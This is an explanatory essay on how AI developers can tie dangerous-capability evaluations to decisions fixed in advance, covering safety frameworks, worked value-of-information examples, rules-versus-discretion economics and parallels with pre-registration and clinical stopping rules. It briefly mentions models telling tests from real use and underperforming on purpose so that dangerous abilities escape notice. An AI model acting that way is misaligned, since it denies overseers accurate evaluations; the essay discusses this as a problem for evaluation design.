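# Deciding in Advance What an AI Evaluation Result Will Change

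## What does it mean to tie an AI evaluation to a decision in advance?

Tying an AI evaluation to a decision in advance means stating, before anyone runs the test, which action the developer will take in response to which result. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run to inform a judgement about risk. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI evaluate their most capable models before release, and often during training, to learn whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Outside evaluators (government institutes, non-profits, companies and academic groups) test models they did not build.

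A statement like that is a decision rule. When a developer publishes one as a promise about its protections, it is called an if-then commitment, a term Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Most of these commitments appear in a developer's safety framework, its standing document on severe risks. Pre-registration of scientific studies and stopping rules in clinical trials are older, related practices.

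### Ability and tendency

Some evaluations measure ability, which is what the model can do when somebody competent tries hard to make it perform. For these, testers may use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Other evaluations measure tendency, which is what the model does when nobody pushes it, such as whether it lies about a task it has failed to finish. A model that can write attack software but reliably refuses to do so has a good tendency and a dangerous ability. The ability is dangerous because a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could train the refusals away.

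Safety frameworks focus more on models' abilities than on their tendencies, and so does some official guidance. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires developers to define risk tiers by capabilities and lets them add "propensities", meaning tendencies. METR is a non-profit that designs tests of dangerous capabilities and advises companies on what to do with them.

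Nobody can test the most feared abilities directly. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes for biological weapons, testers would give reasonably talented people with no relevant training basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. The testers would then compare their success with that of a group who had search engines and textbooks but no model. In practice, testers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a pathogen that does not spread among humans, or have a human expert act as a future AI model to learn which steps need advice most. The most common method when Karnofsky wrote was a set of biology or chemistry questions, which is much cheaper.

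Such questions are far easier than the real task, so a poor score gives the developer decent grounds for ruling out the danger, while a good score shows little except that this particular test can no longer rule it out. A model that scores poorly may still do better with different prompts, more tools or extra training, so testers put effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. They also have to watch for high scores that rest on memorised answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

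### The decisions a result can change

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's precautions at three stages in a model's life: research, deployment inside the company, and deployment to outside users. An evaluation result can matter at any of these stages. The earliest decision concerns training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

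METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an example in which decisions about use and security are separate, because a developer might well meet the requirements for one but not the other. Suppose a model could walk would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. The developer would then need restrictions that stop every user, including its own staff, from getting such help, and security good enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights. Without the restrictions, it could not deploy the model, even internally. Without the security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with that ability until its security was good enough.

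A worrying result can also change the terms of a release without stopping it. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, presented this finding together with stronger safeguards for the release. A result should change nothing if the developer stated beforehand that a score in that range would have no consequences.

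### The parts of a complete rule

A complete decision rule has seven parts: the test, the result that counts, the action, the person who decides, the deadline, the exceptions, and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

Whoever writes the rule has to specify which evaluation the testers will run, on which version of the model, and with how much elicitation. The trigger is the result that puts the decision into effect, and it is something testers can observe, such as a score. A capability threshold instead describes an ability in the world, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. Because the test only approximates that ability, a developer can leave what Karnofsky calls a buffer by setting the trigger low enough that protections begin while the model still seems some way short of the threshold.

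METR said in 2023 that a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. That list includes the test, the trigger and the action. It is easier to forget to name who must act and by when. Without a name and a date, everyone in a company may agree that a result calls for action, but no particular person has to act by a set time.

The early proposals openly allowed exceptions. METR suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's looser version would let a company stop adhering to its commitments once an actor not bound by them was close to building a more capable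 model. The details were still unsettled in 2025. In a talk that year, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director asked what would count as advocating for state intervention in such a case, and whether the company should have to tell the public precisely why the risk had become so high (Painter, 2025).

Inconclusive results deserve as much attention as clear ones, since inexpensive tests produce so many of them. METR (2024) thought that developers should often commit to responding to a first worrying score by pausing to build better evaluations, and hold off on expensive protections against a danger that might not exist. It also recognized that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies took a different approach in 2025, releasing new models with additional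 safeguards when their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

An invented rule shows how much the missing parts matter. Here is a vague version:

> We test our models for biological risk before major releases. If we find concerning capabilities, we will apply appropriate safeguards.

After an alarming result, a developer could add one filter, release the model on schedule and truthfully report that it had kept its word. The words "major", "concerning" and "appropriate" leave all the decisions for later. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve real frameworks, found the same trouble there: commitments so vague that readers struggle to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has kept a promise. The complete version is longer and duller:

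> Before we release a model outside the company, our evaluation team will give sixty volunteers, who have a science degree but no laboratory training, planning problems on the hardest steps in laboratory work with a harmless virus. Thirty volunteers will use a version of the model without refusal training, after two weeks of elicitation. The other thirty will have only a search engine. If the first group's average score is at least double the second group's, we will not release the model, and we will withdraw it from all staff outside the safety team. These restrictions will last until outside testers have spent 300 hours trying and failing to get help with such problems from the model, and until we have moved its weights to machines with no internet connection. The head of safety will declare the result within five working days of the last session, and the restrictions will start that day.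 Only the board may grant an exception, by a recorded vote, and we will publish its reasons within thirty days. If the ratio falls between 1.3 and 2, or if the testers report that they could not finish the elicitation, the same restrictions will apply while we run a larger study. We will set that study's pass mark before it begins and finish it within sixty days. If it is also inconclusive, the restrictions will stay. If the ratio is below 1.3 and the elicitation was complete, this test will not prevent release.

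This could still be a bad rule, because doubling may be the wrong threshold and sixty volunteers may be too few to measure it with any confidence. But the rule is detailed enough that an outsider with access to the records could check whether the company had followed it, and a critic could dispute the numbers before the test began.

### From METR's proposal to twelve frameworks

Painter dates the first formulation of the idea to early 2023 and credits METR, with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal that September under the name "responsible scaling policies". Such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR expected voluntary commitments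 to be insufficient. It edited the page a month after publishing it, after some readers worried that it was presenting such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first company framework a week before METR's page appeared. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the framework's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. A UK government paper for the AI Safety Summit that November similarly advised developers to specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed.

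The idea gained something like official standing in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Four more companies joined later.

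Karnofsky wrote his primer a few months after Seoul. He had helped METR develop the proposal in 2023, and he credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. He treats company policies as prototypes for rules that regulators might one day enforce, and he warned that many evaluations then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

Twelve developers now publish a framework. METR listed them in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, still covered twelve in September 2026. All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories. Of the other eight, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six as having published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices,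 and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers outside the Seoul group, have no published framework either, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety.

### Announcing a test, naming a threshold, naming an action

A developer's framework restricts what the company does after an evaluation only if it names the action the company will take. Announcing certain tests obliges the developer to gather information, and naming a threshold records what level of ability it would regard as dangerous. A developer that has done only these things may have promised less than a reader assumes.

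The Seoul text covers assessment, thresholds and responses in separate paragraphs. Companies are to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" when a model reaches those thresholds. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise defines thresholds as signs that further action is warranted, but acknowledges that it is still an open question how to determine when a model has crossed one.

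Early frameworks differed in how far they fixed the response to a result in advance. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI's first version barred deployment of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after mitigation, and barred further development above "high". Google DeepMind's first version described critical levels of capability and a range of possible mitigations, but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations to apply at which level. Zhu describes the frameworks as a group as defining thresholds, evaluations and consequences, but when METR checked them element by element in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Naver had a halting condition without a capability threshold, and Magic had the reverse.

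Readers can also disagree about whether a given sentence names an action. METR counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. xAI may have changed its text in between, but the version METR quoted already introduced the thresholds and procedures as ones the company "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them.

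## What is gained and lost by fixing the response before the result?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information from a test is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after seeing the result than by choosing without it. Even a very accurate test has zero value for a release decision if the company would release the model on the same terms whatever the score.

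Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive this result for firms that put AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks on their own) in front of customers. In their model, a firm pays people to score samples of the agent's work and can then pay engineers to repair it. If the firm has no engineers to spare, or will follow the same repair schedule whatever the scores are, evaluation does not reduce its losses from failures, and it loses the money it spends on evaluation. They conclude that nobody can judge the evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. The same applies to a developer with a large testing team and no safeguards ready to switch on. A repair schedule that ignores the scores is not a decision rule, because it sets the same action for every result.

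### What a test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100. Adding safeguards causes a loss of 5 and, for simplicity, prevents all of the harm. Without a test, the company should add safeguards every time, because the average loss is 5 with them and 10 (10% of 100) without them.

Now give the company a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

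| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test gives a clear result | 10 | 720 | 730 |

A company that adds safeguards only after an alarm loses 5 on each of the 270 models flagged and 100 on each of the 10 dangerous models the test missed. The total is 1,350 plus 1,000, or 2.35 per model across all 1,000 models. Without the test, the lowest loss it could achieve is 5 per model, so the test is worth 2.65 per model. But the test is worth nothing if the company would treat every model the same way regardless of the result. With or without the test, it would lose 5 per model if it added safeguards to them all, or 10 per model if it released them all without safeguards.

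The answer also depends on what the company believed beforehand. With these costs and error rates, a company that puts the chance of danger above about 30% should add safeguards even if the test finds no danger, and one that puts it below about 1.2% should ignore an alarm. The test can change the best choice only between those figures. Real developers cannot estimate the chance of danger this exactly, but they can ask before paying for a test whether any plausible score would change their decision.

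The value falls quickly if the test misses more dangerous models. Suppose weak elicitation means that it catches only half of them. A company that still drops safeguards after a clear result then loses an average of 6.15 per model, which is worse than ignoring the test and always adding safeguards. The two policies break even when the test catches about 62% of dangerous models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how far a first attempt at elicitation can fall short. In a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

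Apart from the cost of running it, a test can leave a developer worse off only if the developer has promised to act on the result. The quality of a test therefore matters more once a decision depends on it, and the developer should design the test with that decision in mind. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from the decision, and shows how a test can otherwise miss its target with an example about a model's ability to do research on software vulnerabilities. If the model passes a task by retrieving hidden information, testers may learn that it can exploit a weakness but find out little about whether it can do new research. A developer worried about new research would then be basing its decision on the wrong ability.

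### Unclear scores and repeated runs

The example assumed that every test ends in an alarm or a clear result. In practice, testers get a score that someone has to interpret. Suppose the alarm is set at 50% of tasks solved, and the model solves 22 out of 40, or 55%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical range for the model's true success rate, runs from about 40% to 69%, so the true rate could be well below the threshold or well above it. The test would need nearly 400 tasks before a score of 55% put the whole interval above 50%, and difficult tasks in biology or hacking are expensive to write. A developer whose rule covers only clear results will often have to decide how to respond to an unclear one after seeing it.

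A team that wants to launch could also run the test four times and report the lowest score. If the model's true score is exactly at the threshold, so that each run is as likely to land below as above, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the four falls below. Even if each run had only a 20% chance of falling below, that figure would be 59%. The developer therefore has to state in the rule which score counts. The highest score is a natural choice for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, but it produces more false alarms as the number of runs grows. An average is steadier but can hide an occasional success.

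Results also depend on who does the scoring. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened and hid the improvement. Zhang and Esposito also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that an evaluation of this agent went out of date in about five weeks. A frozen AI model should change less than a product in daily service, but people keep building new tools around it, so a rule probably also needs an expiry date for old results.

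### Why commit early?

By this arithmetic, a company that always reasoned well could wait for the result, work out the odds and choose the same action that a good rule written beforehand would have specified. The case for committing early depends on how companies actually behave when a result comes in, and on what other people do before then.

Results tend to arrive when it is hard to think clearly about them, because the company has already paid for the training run, told its customers to expect a launch and perhaps watched a rival release first. People who agreed in January that a certain score would be alarming may decide in June that the tasks were unrealistic or the threshold too cautious. Some of those complaints will be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the governance researcher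 Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own policies. In the worked example, a company that dismisses more than about a third of its alarms, with no skill at telling true ones from false, does worse than if it had never run the test and had added safeguards to everything.

Economists have a more surprising argument, which applies even to a well-intentioned, clear-headed decision-maker. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people do build there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The government has acted sensibly at each point, but the outcome is worse than if it had banned building or had been able to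 convince people that no levees would come.

In a two-period model, a government chooses a policy in each period and the public makes its own choice in each. The public's first choice depends on the policy it expects in period two. By period two that choice has already been made, so a government picking the best policy at that moment ignores how expectations of that policy affected it. Choosing case by case therefore gives the best overall result only if those expectations had no effect on the first choice, or if changes in that choice don't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott found the same pattern in monetary policy, where a government free to pick the best inflation rate each time ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than one held to stable prices.

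An AI developer's own staff are in much the same position as the house builders. If engineers expect the company to release a finished model whether or not its safeguards are ready, they have less reason to finish the safeguards in time. The safeguards are then half done on launch day, and releasing anyway may look like the least bad option. A believable commitment to delay release until the safeguards are ready gives engineers more reason to work on them in the months before launch.

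There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its framework, reported that its earlier commitments had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite of the framework, describes what this involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Making the model hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons required work from many departments with other priorities. People had to build the classifiers into production systems, handle complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, decide on customers' requests for exemptions and get partner companies to run them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without something very like its framework, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the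 effort. He and the company are hardly neutral, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the commitments. But he was arguing for looser commitments, which makes his praise for what the strict ones achieved somewhat more credible.

Early commitment also lets outsiders plan, because a customer or a regulator can see what a bad result would lead to. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer presents as a main attraction. Those who expect dangerous abilities soon can support a commitment because they think it will bring protections soon, while those who expect them much later or never can support it because they think it will require little more than some testing.

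Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds a reason for rules that depends less on expectations. Some officeholders will be short-sighted, greedy or mistaken, and a well-designed rule restricts them a great deal while hindering a far-sighted successor only a little. If bad decision-makers are common enough, even a simple rule is worth having. She also discusses what kind of rule works best, using the example of a central bank that can control inflation through either the exchange rate, which the public can see, or the money supply, which the public can't observe directly. A bank that can bind itself should use whichever gives it tighter control, but one that can't may do better with the exchange rate, even if its control is somewhat looser, because the public can see whether it keeps its word.

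AI developers with voluntary frameworks are in the weaker position because they can rewrite their promises. By Stokey's reasoning, they may do better with a published score on a named test than with a broad expert judgement that tracks the danger more closely but that outsiders cannot check.

### What if the rule is a bad one?

Whoever writes a rule in advance has to guess what dangers future models will pose. The Carnegie Endowment primer includes two caveats: an unforeseen risk might matter more than the listed ones, and if-then commitments suit some harms badly, especially those that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky's answer was that foresight need not be perfect, because different dangers often call for the same protection. For example, good security around a model's weights helps against thieves who want advice on weapons or help breaking into banks, and it would probably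 help against uses nobody has listed.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a similar compromise in saving and spending. The people in the model want freedom because they expect to learn more about their own needs, but they also want limits because they expect to be tempted to spend. The best plan in this model always includes a minimum level of saving. A developer could likewise commit in advance to a minimum set of protections for a given result and stay free to add more.

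Badly chosen thresholds are harder to deal with. Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are more difficult to get right than he had believed. People who must carry out a requirement they find unreasonable may satisfy its wording and forget its purpose, which he calls "goodharting". A requirement can also draw effort away from better uses. He considers Anthropic's work on limiting how fast data can leave its systems a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect duller improvements to its general security.

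Thresholds that seemed clear when they were written have also proved vague in use. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

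This is a serious objection to a rule with a single threshold. A rule that also sets a response to inconclusive results can still work, provided the burden of that response is small enough to justify on weak evidence. Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards on such evidence in 2025.

Whether a company should act on alarms that are often false depends on the cost of the response. In the worked example, 180 of the 270 alarms, or two in three, come from safe models. The company should still act on every alarm, because an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 33%, and at that level any measure that prevents the harm is worth taking if it costs less than about 33. Safeguards that cost 5 are well within that limit. A long pause that cost 50 would not be worth taking, and a company that had promised one after every alarm would have made a bad promise. Since its staff could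 no longer choose a different response, they would also have had a reason to avoid the pause by not reading the result as an alarm. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this problem as one of its own reasons for changing its framework: reaching the higher thresholds would have led to very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

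Treating the planned response as a default can keep most of the benefit of a rule while allowing for mistakes. The response goes ahead unless a named person records an override, with reasons, before the release. A manager who has learned something that the people who wrote the rule didn't know can then act on it, but can't let the rule lapse by doing nothing.

Overrides still need to be rare or very well informed. Suppose a second look at each alarm in the example correctly dismissed half of the false ones. That would reduce losses by 0.45 per model. If it also dismissed just one in twenty of the true alarms, it would add 0.43 in losses, offsetting nearly all of the reduction. This is because an unnecessary safeguard wastes 5, while wrongly dismissing an alarm loses 95 more than heeding it would have.

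According to the Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), a public summary of Kydland and Prescott's work, a drawback of binding rules is that they restrict governments when something unexpected happens. Later central banking reforms in New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area therefore left decisions open but gave them to independent central bankers with a stated goal of stable prices. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to fix the level of risk it will accept and let someone with no stake in the launch decide whether a model exceeds it.

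### Rivals who make no promises

A company that keeps a burdensome promise may lose ground to one that never made it, and if the second company is also less careful, the world could end up less safe. Many commitments therefore contain an exception for competitors' behaviour. Karnofsky says his plan never called for responsible companies to slow down alone. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else, because a company can be unable for a long time to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Outsiders would probably think that a company pausing then was raising a false alarm.

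Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, accept that the competitive problem is real but give more weight to what a pause could achieve. They think a pause would be a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might lead others to act. They don't think a company would get the same reaction if it published a report that acknowledged an unacceptable risk and then justified releasing the model. They still prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep.

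That seems right, within limits, and it favours modest promises from the start, because withdrawing a promise can damage trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the company's abandonment of earlier commitments as a question of trust, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in its word. A developer can limit the problem by separating the protections it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt together. Inexpensive safeguards belong in the first group, since competition is a poor reason to omit them.

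### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics reject the arrangement at a more basic level. They include campaigners who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that testing for dangerous capabilities starts from the assumption that companies may carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger. Since leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, these critics think companies should first have to prove that their work won't. They add that the popularity of evaluations draws money and talented people away from the campaign for laws requiring such proof.

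Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more. A low score may mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or that the model underperformed on purpose. A policy of releasing every model that hasn't failed would therefore assume a model is safe when the tests may have missed what it can do.

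A decision rule doesn't have to work that way, because the developer chooses what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear, and that choice largely settles who carries the burden of proof. In the worked example, a company with no test should add safeguards whenever it puts the chance of danger above 5%. If it puts the chance at 10%, anyone who wants to leave the safeguards out has to produce the evidence. Actual frameworks combine the two approaches. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they commonly require a test of capabilities first and then, once protections are in place, an analysis of the remaining risk or a structured argument that the model is safe.

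This reply won't satisfy critics who object to building the model, since a rule about release takes effect after much of the work is done. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could do serious harm during training or internal use. The Carnegie Endowment primer conceded that people who consider the risks huge and imminent would probably never find its approach cautious enough. Karnofsky later wrote that the early proposals had overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe. That explains why such a standard has been hard to obtain, not whether it is right.

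Defenders of evaluations also answer that tests inform people who have no say over the release. Barnett and Thiergart, despite their doubts, list several such uses. Results help scientists understand how abilities develop, give society warning of jobs that AI may soon automate, and give governments shared facts to debate when they consider new restrictions. A test that could not change a company's decision may still be useful to a legislator or a hospital's security team. Karnofsky, who sees company policies as prototypes for regulation, would dispute the claim that evaluation work competes with regulation.

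This wider audience gains more when the results are clear. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When its biological tests came back ambiguous, it could still justify adding safeguards to its own models, but found it had only a weak case for persuading others.

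## What do pre-registration in science and stopping rules in medicine show?

Scientists had trouble with unwelcome results long before AI developers did, and many now use pre-registration to limit the problem. Before collecting data, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository. They can keep the record private until they publish and can still depart from the plan. But readers can compare the record with the finished paper to see which results the researchers set out to look for and which they came across along the way.

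### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Suppose a team tests a drug that does nothing and measures 14 outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. By convention, the team calls a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) that at least one will show a significant difference. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but a team can also choose among time points, groups of patients and statistical methods, which raises it. If the team picks its main outcome after seeing the results, a reader who sees only that outcome cannot know that the other 13 showed no significant difference.

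In *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) blame conflicting incentives when some researchers rewrite their hypotheses to match the data or leave disappointing experiments unpublished. Researchers learn early that they must not push their data towards the answer they want, but then find that journals and funders reward clear, positive findings.

Ordinary pre-registration makes this easier to detect but leaves the reward in place, because a journal can still reject a paper for finding nothing. A registered report also removes the reward. The authors send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before doing the study, and reviewers criticise the design while it can still be changed. If the editors approve the plan, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions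 that the evidence supports. The authors then register the plan, run the study and submit the full paper, with any unplanned analyses labelled. Reviewers check that the paper meets the conditions, and the editors may not reject it because of its results or a new objection to the method.

The editors have in effect promised to act the same way whatever the result. This works well for a journal because authors no longer gain anything by embellishing their findings, but it would defeat the purpose of a test before an AI release.

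### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements in heart medicine, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Before publishing their results, the investigators in all the later trials had registered their main outcome in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that opened in 2000. None of the earlier investigators had.

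Kaplan and Irvin also looked at what the later investigators could have reported if they had been free to choose which outcome to report. In 12 of the 25 trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some other cardiovascular measure. With that freedom, almost half of the later trials might have counted as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations. For example, the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design doesn't allow causal inference. In this sample, registration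 and the year 2000 coincide exactly, so no analysis of these 55 trials could separate their effects. Also, "registered before publication" doesn't mean registered before the trial began. By their list of start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, when there was no such database to register in.

Psychologists have found a similar gap. Chambers and Tzavella report a comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), who checked whether the results in each paper supported its first hypothesis. They failed to do so in 4% of ordinary papers and 56% of registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time about questions worth studying, so some of the failures are probably missing from ordinary journals. But authors may choose riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their paper whatever the result, and the people who choose registered reports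 may be unusually careful to begin with. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made the groups more alike by matching each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers. Results again supported the hypotheses less often in the registered reports, and the cause remained undetermined.

The evidence for pre-registration without a promise to publish is weaker. A comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 matched unregistered ones did not find a lower share of positive results among the pre-registered studies, although they tended to have larger samples. An editor's promise to publish may change behaviour more than a registered plan does. This is only a guess, because the two sets of studies differ in other ways, but it fits the argument about incentives.

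In an experiment that Chambers and Tzavella describe, 353 scientists judged registered reports to be clearly more rigorous than comparable ordinary papers and about as creative. The similar creativity ratings are evidence against a worry among some scientists that fixed plans make for dull research.

### Plans that nobody checks

Registering a plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. Each check took between one and seven hours. In 58 trials (87%), researchers had dropped, added or demoted outcomes without telling readers. Overall, they had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without identifying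 them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if a trial's authors openly declared it, so these figures measure concealment and carelessness rather than changes of plan in general. The team also did not judge whether a particular switch altered what doctors should conclude from the trial, so some switches may have been harmless.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes, yet the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Trials had public registries, official standards and legal backing in several countries, but it still took a team of volunteers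 to show how often authors ignored their plans. A developer that quietly rewrites a threshold in its safety framework before a test does much the same as a trial team that switches outcomes, and outsiders will notice only if somebody keeps the old version and compares it with the new one.

### When does an interim result end a trial?

Pre-registration sets out how researchers will analyse their data, but not what a doctor, a regulator or a company will do about the result. Drug trials link results to decisions more closely. A company usually discusses its primary endpoint, the main measure of whether the drug works, with the regulator beforehand. A drug that fails on that endpoint is much harder to get approved, although the endpoint alone doesn't determine the regulator's decision. A stopping rule is closer to a decision rule because it links a particular interim result to ending the trial.

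Investigators want to look at the data before a trial ends so that they can stop it if one treatment is plainly killing people. But each look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. If a team applies the usual 5% significance threshold halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false success rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced looks, it reaches about 14%.

The O'Brien-Fleming method deals with this by requiring very strong evidence early and relaxing the standard later. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* applies it to a trial that treats symptomless yeast infections in pregnant women to prevent premature births. Halfway through, the difference between the groups must be so large that chance would produce it in only about one in 320 trials (P = 0.0031). At the end, the standard is P = 0.0497, so the early look barely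 tightens the ordinary 5% threshold. A result of P = 0.02 would therefore count as a success at the end but would not cross the boundary at the halfway point.

A data monitoring committee independent of the trial, rather than the researchers running it, sees the interim results in confidence. In *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, a trial in intensive-care patients, the committee's charter set out a safety check for when half the patients had joined. A statistician who didn't know which group had received which treatment would first compare hospital deaths between the two groups. If the difference was significant at P < 0.017, the statistician would adjust for how ill the patients had been at the start. If it was still significant, the committee would learn which group was which and would consider recommending that the trial stop if the treatment was clearly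 doing harm.

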